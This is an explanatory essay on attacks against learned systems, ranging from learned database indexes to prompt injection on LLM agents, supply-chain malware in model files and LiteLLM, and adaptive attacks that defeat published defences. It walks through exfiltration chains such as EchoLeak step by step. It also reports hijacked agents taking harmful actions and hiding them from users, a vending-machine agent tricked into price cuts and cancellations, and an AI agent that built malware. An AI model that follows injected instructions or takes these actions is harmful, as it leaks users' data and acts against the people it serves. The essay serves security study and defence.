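An attack during use is more effective because ALEX has already arranged its nodes for different data. New keys fill the gaps, push existing keys away from their predicted positions, and force nodes to expand or split. Jue concluded that this maintenance causes most of the damage. The attack was less effective on a Facebook dataset, where the inserted keys all fell within a narrow part of the sorted order, so they affected only a small region of the index.

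The attack during use is more worrying in practice, because an attacker who chose keys at random from the overall range often did as much damage by the end as one who could see ALEX's internal structure. The attacker needs permission to insert records, but many customers of a shared database have it. Jue compared ALEX with a B-tree only in the static tests, so it isn't clear how much the same insertions would have slowed a B-tree.

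Yang and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on the unpatched index, probably in part because they counted the time spent on insertions and retraining. Jue timed only the lookups between batches. A busy database has to handle lookups, insertions and retraining at the same time, so its users would probably notice slowdowns larger than Jue measured.

### Defending a learned index

A secret random hash function solved a similar problem in hash tables, but it does not work here. Scrambling the keys would prevent an attacker from choosing where they land. It would also destroy the patterns the model relies on and the sorted order that lets a database find all the records between two dates.

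Filtering out suspicious keys is difficult too. Sato and colleagues proved that an attacker can always do the most damage with keys placed next to legitimate ones, or next to other poison keys that are themselves beside legitimate ones. In their earlier paper, they proved a similar result for indexes that minimise the average squared error. Methods that remove outliers therefore have little to find, and a strict filter would also reject ordinary clusters, such as a batch of consecutive order numbers.

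Designers can instead guarantee a limit on the worst case, as the PGM-index does. Such a limit would prevent a crash like ALEX's. An operator can get partial protection by capping the memory an index may use. An attacker can still make the capped index refuse new records, but the rest of the database keeps running. However, people choose a learned index because it normally performs much better than its worst case, and an attacker can take away some of that advantage without exceeding the guaranteed limit.

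A database could stop timing leaks by taking the same time over every answer. That time would have to be as long as the slowest possible lookup, since any later answer would reveal something. In tests by Sato and colleagues on the clean YCSB data, an average lookup took 0.65 microseconds with the PGM-index and 0.80 with the B+-tree. If the database held back every PGM-index answer until one microsecond had passed, the PGM-index would be slower than the B+-tree. Learning speeds up typical lookups by using patterns specific to the data, and constant-time answers remove that gain. The PGM-index would still save memory, which may be enough reason to use it, but that reason doesn't apply to a query optimiser like BAO, whose only purpose is speed.

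Random delays take less time on average but give weaker protection. If the delays vary by ten times as much as the timing difference an attacker is looking for, the attacker can average 1,000 timings to reduce the uncertainty to about a third of that difference.

A database could also build a separate model for each customer. This removes the path between customers, but each model then has less data to learn from, and the database must train and store many more models. For sensitive data, an operator may do better to keep the B-tree.

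### How widely are learned systems used?

Most of these attacks target research software, which companies have been slow to adopt. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) finds that the industry is hesitant to deploy learned query optimisers, even though research on them is growing rapidly.

Some systems do use learned indexes. The open-source search engine Manticore Search uses the PGM-index for its secondary indexes, which are on by default for all numeric and text fields. According to Sato and colleagues, the open-source database Infinity also uses structures based on the PGM-index. Yang and colleagues mention a learned index that Google built on top of its Bigtable database, but say that large shared databases generally do not use the technique yet.

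The PGM-index results are the most relevant to someone running Manticore Search. A stranger who can add records could make the index larger and somewhat slower, but the crashes found in ALEX depend on how ALEX splits its nodes. Timing attacks could matter if several customers keep private data in the same index. None of these studies tested Manticore itself, and other work and network delays on a real server would make the timings noisier than in a laboratory.

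Companies seem more willing to add learning to an existing optimiser than to replace it. *Query Optimization in the Wild* compares the first approach to fitting a pacemaker and the second to a heart transplant. One of its examples is a feature that compares the number of rows the optimiser expected with the number a query returned, then adjusts the optimiser's assumptions for later queries. Past queries can therefore affect how long later ones take, so response times can reveal information about past queries. The feature probably reveals less than BAO does because it adjusts only a few assumptions, but it shows that a database can leak information this way even if nobody describes it as a learned system.

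## What changes when the learned component reads text and takes actions?

A language model that controls other software can do much more harm than a learned database index, where a bad prediction only delays the right answer. Such a model, called an agent, reads a request, chooses tools such as an email program or a web browser, and acts on what they return, often over many steps. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, who can hide instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. The damage depends mostly on what the agent can access and change.

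### Instructions and data in one sequence

SQL injection has a similar cause, in that the database treats a visitor's data as part of its instructions. But web programmers can prevent it completely with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose number is __", and sends the visitor's text separately. The gap can only hold a value, so this works for every possible input. If a visitor types `1' OR 1=1--`, the database looks for a customer with that exact text as their number and finds none.

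A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

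Developers mark where each part of a prompt begins and train models to rank the parts. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to prioritise the most trusted source when instructions from safety policies, developers, users and online text conflict. But the model learns this ranking from examples, so it sometimes makes mistakes, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause them. The right behaviour is also hard to specify. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, the agent has to follow some of the page's instructions and ignore others.

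### Direct and indirect injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes attacks by who supplies the malicious text. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies it. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model break its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, and the user is usually the victim.

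Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against indirect injection, because the injected instruction can be one that users legitimately give. Plenty of users have good reason to ask a model to forward last month's messages to a certain address. The same instruction is an attack when an outsider has planted it in text the model reads.

The indirect attacker usually knows neither the private data nor exactly what the user will ask. Shi and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the text $x_{adv}$ that solves

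$$\max_{x_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A\big(M(x_{user},\, d_{priv},\, x_{adv}),\, d_{priv}\big)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ is the user's request and $d_{priv}$ is the private data. $A$ is 1 if the model's output contains a working command that sends the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The average is over all requests and private data the attacker might encounter. An outsider can't calculate this average, but an attacker can estimate it by testing the attack on made-up requests and data.

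Prompt injection is a form of evasion, but it gives the attacker an advantage because a good injection works on many users, while an adversarial image usually has to fool a model about one picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could hijack every agent that summarises it.

### Permissions as part of the attack surface

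Take an assistant that summarises incoming email. What a hidden instruction can achieve depends on the assistant's other connections.

| The assistant can also | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|
| Do nothing else | A misleading summary |
| Read private files | A summary that shows the user the wrong files |
| Read private files and send data out | Theft of the files |
| Delete files, make payments or change code | Direct damage, even with no private data |

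An attacker can steal data through a model only if the model has untrusted text in its input, access to private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's instruction. NIST's definition of an attack surface includes the points where an attacker can cause an effect or extract data, so each new tool the model can use enlarges the surface, even if the model itself doesn't change.

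Security engineers have an older term for this weakness, the "confused deputy", which is a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it reads.

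Many products don't follow that rule. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, can make coding agents access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Browser agents are especially exposed. Anthropic notes that every page, advertisement and script could carry an injection, and that the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files. Ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, as one specialist told Fortune (2025), whereas these agents let web content shape their behaviour.

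An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent without prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a browser. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, without checking that the user had made it. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. This was an ordinary programming mistake, but the agent's permissions made it serious. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

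### EchoLeak, from the email to the data loss

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a normal business request to a person, so a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch prompt injection lets it through.
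2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and puts them all into one prompt.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer and leaves out any mention of the email. A filter should have removed outside links, but it misses this one because of an unusual format.
4. The address is supposedly that of an image, so the employee's software tries to load it automatically. Nobody has to click.
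5. The software accepts images only from approved sites. A Microsoft Teams service is on the approved list and will fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker's link goes through Teams. The request carries the data to the attacker's server.

Only the first and third steps exploited a learned component. The link filter and the list of approved sites were conventional software, and a better link filter would have stopped the theft even with the model hijacked. Closing only the Teams route would have left a weaker version of the attack that required the employee to click a link.

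Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before its disclosure in June, and reported no known use against customers. The flaw's severity is partly a matter of judgement. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

The same paper describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search the web and a user's Gmail account. The attacker sent an email with invisible text instructing the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with those messages written into it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The request came from the agent's servers rather than the user's computer, so the security logs of the user's employer might not have recorded it.

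### Memory and tool descriptions

EchoLeak worked only when Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. An attack can last longer if it gets into text that the agent reads in every session. Many agents keep a memory, a set of notes that they save in one conversation and reload in later ones. If an injected instruction makes the agent save a note, the note can influence future sessions even after the user has deleted the original message. The note may also look more trustworthy than the message, since the agent wrote it. Constantin lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026.

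Tool descriptions give attackers a similar opening. An agent learns what a tool does and how to call it from a short text that usually comes from the tool's supplier. A malicious supplier can include other instructions in this text, or add them in an update after the customer has approved the tool. These instructions act much like a backdoor, but they are in readable text rather than the model's parameters, so an operator who finds them can delete them without retraining the model.

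### How often do the attacks work?

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To count as a success, an attempt had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most cases, hide this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

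Participants could retry as often as they liked, and they saw the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much. On the other hand, the agents took only one turn, so the competition did not cover poisoned memory or an attack that builds up over a long exchange. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that the attackers were not running out of ideas. (Several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models took part, but participants saw the models under random false names.)

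Gray Swan also turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark. In Anthropic's September 2026 results, the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one try and 1.0% with 15. With 15 tries, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the best model from another company and in 24% to 53% against most of the others. The attacks did not adapt to the model, and the comparison leaves out models that competition participants had attacked directly.

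Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1 gave very different results. The extra safeguards in the table check incoming text for injected instructions. For web browsing, a second check can block risky actions.

| Task | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Success per try, without and with extra safeguards | Scenarios hijacked despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Fixed attacks developed on an older model | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 0 of 110 |
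| Operating a computer through its screen | Automated, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding | Automated, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | A stronger version of the same attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The zero for web browsing is encouraging, but even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.7% of scenarios. The coding figures overstate the risk. Anthropic calls that test highly permissive because a real attacker knows less about the target system and risks detection with every try.

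The last row also shows that a safeguard against misuse by customers made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. When a filter flags a request as possibly helpful for hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, where attacks must have succeeded roughly nine times out of ten. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the filter may have left it the easier ones.

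OpenAI reports lower failure rates on its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks was therefore 0.21%, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also gives the 3.77% figure. The attacks came from OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so the result is better evidence about familiar kinds of attack than about new ones. It is also an average per try, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's rates for 15 or 200 tries.

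### Better models and better attackers

Newer models are harder to hijack with known attacks. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, reported that the model failed 4.7% of the time after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate after ten tries was 0.7%, although the attacks were not the same. Models seem to have improved just as much at resisting attacks when they operate a computer through its screen. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th try, equivalent to 11 of 14 scenarios, though none succeeded in a coding test. Fable 5.1 failed in two of 14 scenarios.

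Low attack success rates call for caution, because they may only mean that nobody has yet tried a good enough attacker. After Claude Opus 5 prevented every attack in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September tests found successful attacks in seven of 110 new browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with them, so the claim about the protected product held up. In coding, however, replacing an older automated attacker with a stronger one on the same scenarios raised the success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards from 2.68% to 90.93%. Even with safeguards, the stronger attacker hijacked Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

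More capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to hijack, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness. In the stronger coding test, without safeguards, 19.47% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, far fewer than against Opus 5, which is from a higher tier of Anthropic's range.

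### Can training solve the problem inside the model?

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents the optimistic case. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red and a group of defending models together, rewarding the attacker for successful hijacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. It then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6. On its hardest test of direct injection, failures fell to a sixth of their level four months earlier, with no loss of general ability. One family of attacks had success rates above 95% on GPT‑5.1 but below 10% on GPT‑5.6 Sol. If automated attackers keep improving along with the models they help to train, developers might find most attacks before criminals do.

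In the same work, GPT-Red hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. A developer who relied on human testers would have thought the model far safer than it was. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

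Training an agent on more attacks may not make it safer if the attacks are too alike. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

Shi and colleagues argue that training alone can't fully solve prompt injection, because nobody can list every possible attack. They still recommend it because they found it makes models harder to attack without noticeably harming their other abilities, and they want further defences at every layer of the system. David C goes further, arguing that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection, because training only tries to teach models a boundary between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't have. According to The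 Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. In 2026 it was still combining training with monitoring and other safeguards.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do now than about how far training can go. Training does not give the guarantee that a parameterised query does. It leaves some rate of failure, and how low that rate has to be depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each success. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, a thousand attempts would produce about two hijacks on average. That may be tolerable for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, but it is much harder to accept for one that can pay a stranger's invoice unsupervised. David C advises limiting such a system's actions with ordinary code, or not using a language model for the job. Designs that keep untrusted text away from powerful tools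 take the first approach.

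## How often are learned components attacked in practice, and by what route?

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people are trying it. Incident reports suggest that the most damaging compromises of AI products still come through ordinary software and stolen credentials. Attackers also target the models themselves, but mostly with crude methods that need no mathematics.

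### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, argued in a May 2020 essay that attackers would usually get into systems that use machine learning through insecure software. The essay, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), discusses stickers that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Someone who broke into the computer could swap the two labels instead, which is far easier, and the software would not detect the change. Similarly, a thief can reconstruct a model from its answers or break in and copy the file.

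Schneier compares attacks on machine learning to attacks on encryption. Academics publish ways to break ciphers, but in practice attackers mostly bypass the cipher through the surrounding software and computers. Schneier admits that the comparison is limited, because machine learning is much less mathematically sound than encryption, and an attacker who only sends inputs to a model takes less risk than one who breaks into a network. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on models in their products in the previous three years. Schneier expected the surrounding software to become the weakest link as the science of defending models improved, but defenses against prompt injection, at least, are still incomplete.

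In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

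In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This is good evidence that attackers seldom need gradients, but it doesn't show that they avoid attacking models. The old tricks were attacks on a learned component, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that these tricks can still evade modern detectors. Gradients only speed up the search for a change that works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), for example, considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

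The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an investigator who finds a page that fooled a detector usually can't tell whether the attacker computed the change or guessed it. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded at the end of their conference talk that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against network intrusion detectors. One plausible reason it gives is that outsiders can't easily query these detectors. But the paper argues against resource-intensive defences, so a shortage of attacks supports its argument.

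### The software around the model

Loading a model can run code, even though a model is mostly a long list of numbers. Python's old "pickle" format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can write instructions that run any command. Newer formats avoid this, but a model may still come with Python files that the user's software runs if the user allows it.

Many of these files come from Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, found by the security firm JFrog, that contained a program for stealing credentials. Anyone who loaded the model and allowed outside code would have run the program before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the fake, and 14 seconds after the upload the program ran on the agent's own machine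 and published the agent's keys. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Refusing permission for a repository's custom code doesn't always stop the code from running. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. In July 2026, Hugging Face also confirmed a cyberattack on the site itself, powered by an AI agent, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*.

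An attacker can also hide a command in the text that surrounds a prompt. People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF files, which include a chat template, a small script that formats every prompt. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. Two had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely added after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Their template later made the model begin every reply with a command that unpacks and starts the program. The other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

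The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads, and most of them may have infected nobody. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that the two models with the hidden program, which had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, contained no command to start it until 26 November, the day before Düzgün published. According to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), the site had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. That rate is low, but a search for hidden programs and altered templates can't find a backdoor trained into the parameters.

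Once an organisation has loaded a model, a serving framework passes users' requests to it and returns the answers. An attacker who exploits a bug in the framework may be able to read the prompts, copy the model or replace it. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues examined 854 machine learning repositories. The most frequent problems were all of kinds much older than deep learning: denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

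Training pipelines, the programs that gather data and run the training, hold credentials for the systems they connect. An intruder in the pipeline could add poisoned examples after the filtering step, which is the main obstacle for an outsider.

Hardware faults are the most unusual route. In an attack called Rowhammer, reading one row of a memory chip repeatedly can disturb neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1. Computers often store a parameter as 32 bits, eight of which set its scale. If a parameter is 0.1 and the highest of those eight bits flips, the value becomes about $3.4 \times 10^{37}$, and one such number can ruin every answer the model gives. Researchers have done this in laboratories, but there seems to be no public report of a criminal using it against a model, probably because the other routes are much easier.

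### LiteLLM, from entry to extortion

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use more than 100 language model providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of it to the Python Package Index, the public site where most Python programmers get libraries. The group had already compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for vulnerabilities.

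According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), TeamPCP got into this series of projects through compromised packages and malicious proposals to change their code. SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers did not breach LiteLLM's source code repository. A customer who checked the published source would therefore probably have found nothing wrong.

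Customers' computers then installed the new versions as they would any update. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reported that the malware collected credentials, spread through clusters of connected servers and installed conventional backdoors. Across the campaign, the attackers took keys to Amazon's cloud and to GitHub, where companies store their code. They made money from the keys by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, worked on many cases.

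LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, or about three million a day, but this is a poor measure of the number of victims. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, and only those that fetched one of the two bad versions were exposed.

The case fits Schneier's prediction very well, because nobody had to fool a model. Language models still mattered, because using them gave companies a reason to install the library and to keep keys to several AI services in one place. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that an intruder could use a victim's own AI systems to find sensitive files faster, but it does not say that TeamPCP did this.

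More broadly, the group found that attackers in early 2026 had made no breakthrough against the security of leading models and were relying on familiar supply chain tactics, such as malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. But attackers also targeted the model itself, in plain English. The same report describes hackers telling Google's Gemini model that it was a network security expert to get its help finding flaws in routers, which the group calls a simple form of prompt injection.

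### Prompt injection on the open web

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of prompt injection so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most were copies of one another, with 54 templates covering 95% of them. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

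Few of these instructions resemble the attacks that security researchers demonstrate. An instruction could count under more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose it as a bot | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, website, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Run a destructive or unauthorised command | 157 |
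| Steal data | 13 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. The instructions also rarely work. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

Google reached a similar conclusion from a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them apparently experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base.

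Later reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites, found by the security company Zscaler, that hide text to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Neither report counts victims or losses, so neither changes the overall picture much.

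Both sweeps covered only the public web. An attacker who wants one company's files has little reason to post instructions publicly and would do better to send them by email, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The 13 attempts at theft are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers try it.

Sorting instructions by purpose is also harder than the table suggests. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this a measure against abuse and said it would stop. A researcher could reasonably have classified those prompts as either bot detection or theft.

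### What the other counts measure

Foundjem and colleagues compiled 93 distinct threats to machine learning. They took 26 from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Each kind of attack is counted once, whether criminals use it every day or it has been used only once. More than half of the threats come from the research papers, which record what researchers have managed to do.

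Vulnerability databases count flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A bug in a library gets an entry because someone can fix it and issue a new version, but a classifier's general weakness to inputs chosen to fool it usually doesn't. A count based on these databases will therefore make ordinary software look like the main problem almost regardless of what attackers do.

The main sources all have gaps, and several come from organisations that benefit if readers take a particular view of the threat.

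| Source | Likely to detect | Likely to miss | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Break-ins that victims paid to have investigated, and misuse of Gemini | Quiet evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks | Google sells both security services and a leading model |
| Google's web sweep | Common phrases on public pages | Unusual wording, email, most social media | The same |
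| Khodayari and colleagues | Instructions on public pages and in data sent with them | Email and private documents | A widespread problem makes a stronger paper |
| Düzgün's scan | Programs and commands hidden in model files | Backdoors in the parameters | Düzgün also offers a scanner for such files |
| AI Incident Database | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Attacks with no visible victim | No obvious commercial one |

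A source with a commercial interest can still report accurate figures. Google benefits from saying that leading models are resilient because it sells one, but its account of LiteLLM agrees with those of other companies. Düzgün's count of malicious files is more believable than the headline because anyone can check the files.

### What practitioners report

In 2020, a team led by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The organisations named poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. The interviews measured worry and preparedness, not how often attacks happen.

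Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for a paper published in 2022. Grosse presented the results at a research seminar that July, and Apruzzese and colleagues recall the striking finding that practitioners didn't regard most of the attacks in the literature as a problem. People from industry at the seminar kept saying that "real attackers guess".

A larger survey of 271 practitioners in 2024 compared the six most studied attacks with the systems people ran. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that a real one would seldom have. This seems a fairer summary of the dispute than either extreme. However, the survey predates most of today's agents, which routinely accept text from strangers, so an attacker can send them malicious text by email without inside information.

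Surveys also share a weakness with the incident collections, in that people can only report the attacks they know about.

### Why are there so few reports?

A public report appears only if somebody notices an attack, recognises it as one and decides to tell people. Suppose that victims notice 20% of attacks on their models, correctly identify half of those and publish a tenth of what they identify. Only 1% of attacks then become public, so each report stands for 100 attacks. Ransomware is different because the attacker announces it. If a quarter of victims go public, each report stands for four attacks. A database with equal numbers of both would hide a 25-fold difference. (These percentages are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

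The most likely explanation is still that gradient-based evasion attacks are rare. Criminals choose the easiest method that works, and for phishing the old tricks are often enough. Large companies also make their systems hard to probe. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam filter has several layers that mix learned and hand-written checks, and it delays its verdict so that a spammer learns little from each attempt.

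A lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence when the attacks are on privacy. Membership inference and the extraction of memorised text use ordinary queries, and the person whose data leaks gets no warning. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that between July and November 2026 the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials. Strangers later visited some of the addresses and tried out cloud credentials. Dragos blamed break-ins at providers, companies that read customers' prompts without permission, and careless handling of data. An ordinary customer with no planted secrets would have had no way to detect the leak, which undermines any count that relies on victims coming forward. The route was again mostly conventional, which supports Schneier's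 side of the argument.

A company that discovers an attack may have no legal duty to report it, depending on the country and the harm, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Some victims disclose attacks because publicity benefits them. For example, Anthropic's accusation that three companies had copied Claude also supported its case for export controls.

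## How far can learned components be defended?

Incident reports are too sparse to show whether a defence works, so researchers have to attack it themselves. Their results depend heavily on how hard they try. Defences inside a model have made attacks more difficult, but determined testers have got past nearly all of them. Ordinary code around the model gives firmer protection by limiting what the model can do when an attack succeeds, though it also blocks some useful tasks.

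### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" would get a perfect score if every attack on the list used that phrase, but an attacker could beat it by rewording the instruction. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

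Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. They used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient methods estimate which tokens to swap. These are unreliable on text, so the researchers used them on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever worked.
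- In a search, a language model rewrites the most promising attacks from a growing pool, and a program keeps the best.
- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as handling email and booking travel, fixed attacks beat it as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search beat it over 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four classifiers that screen text for injections, the most resistant failed 71% of the time.

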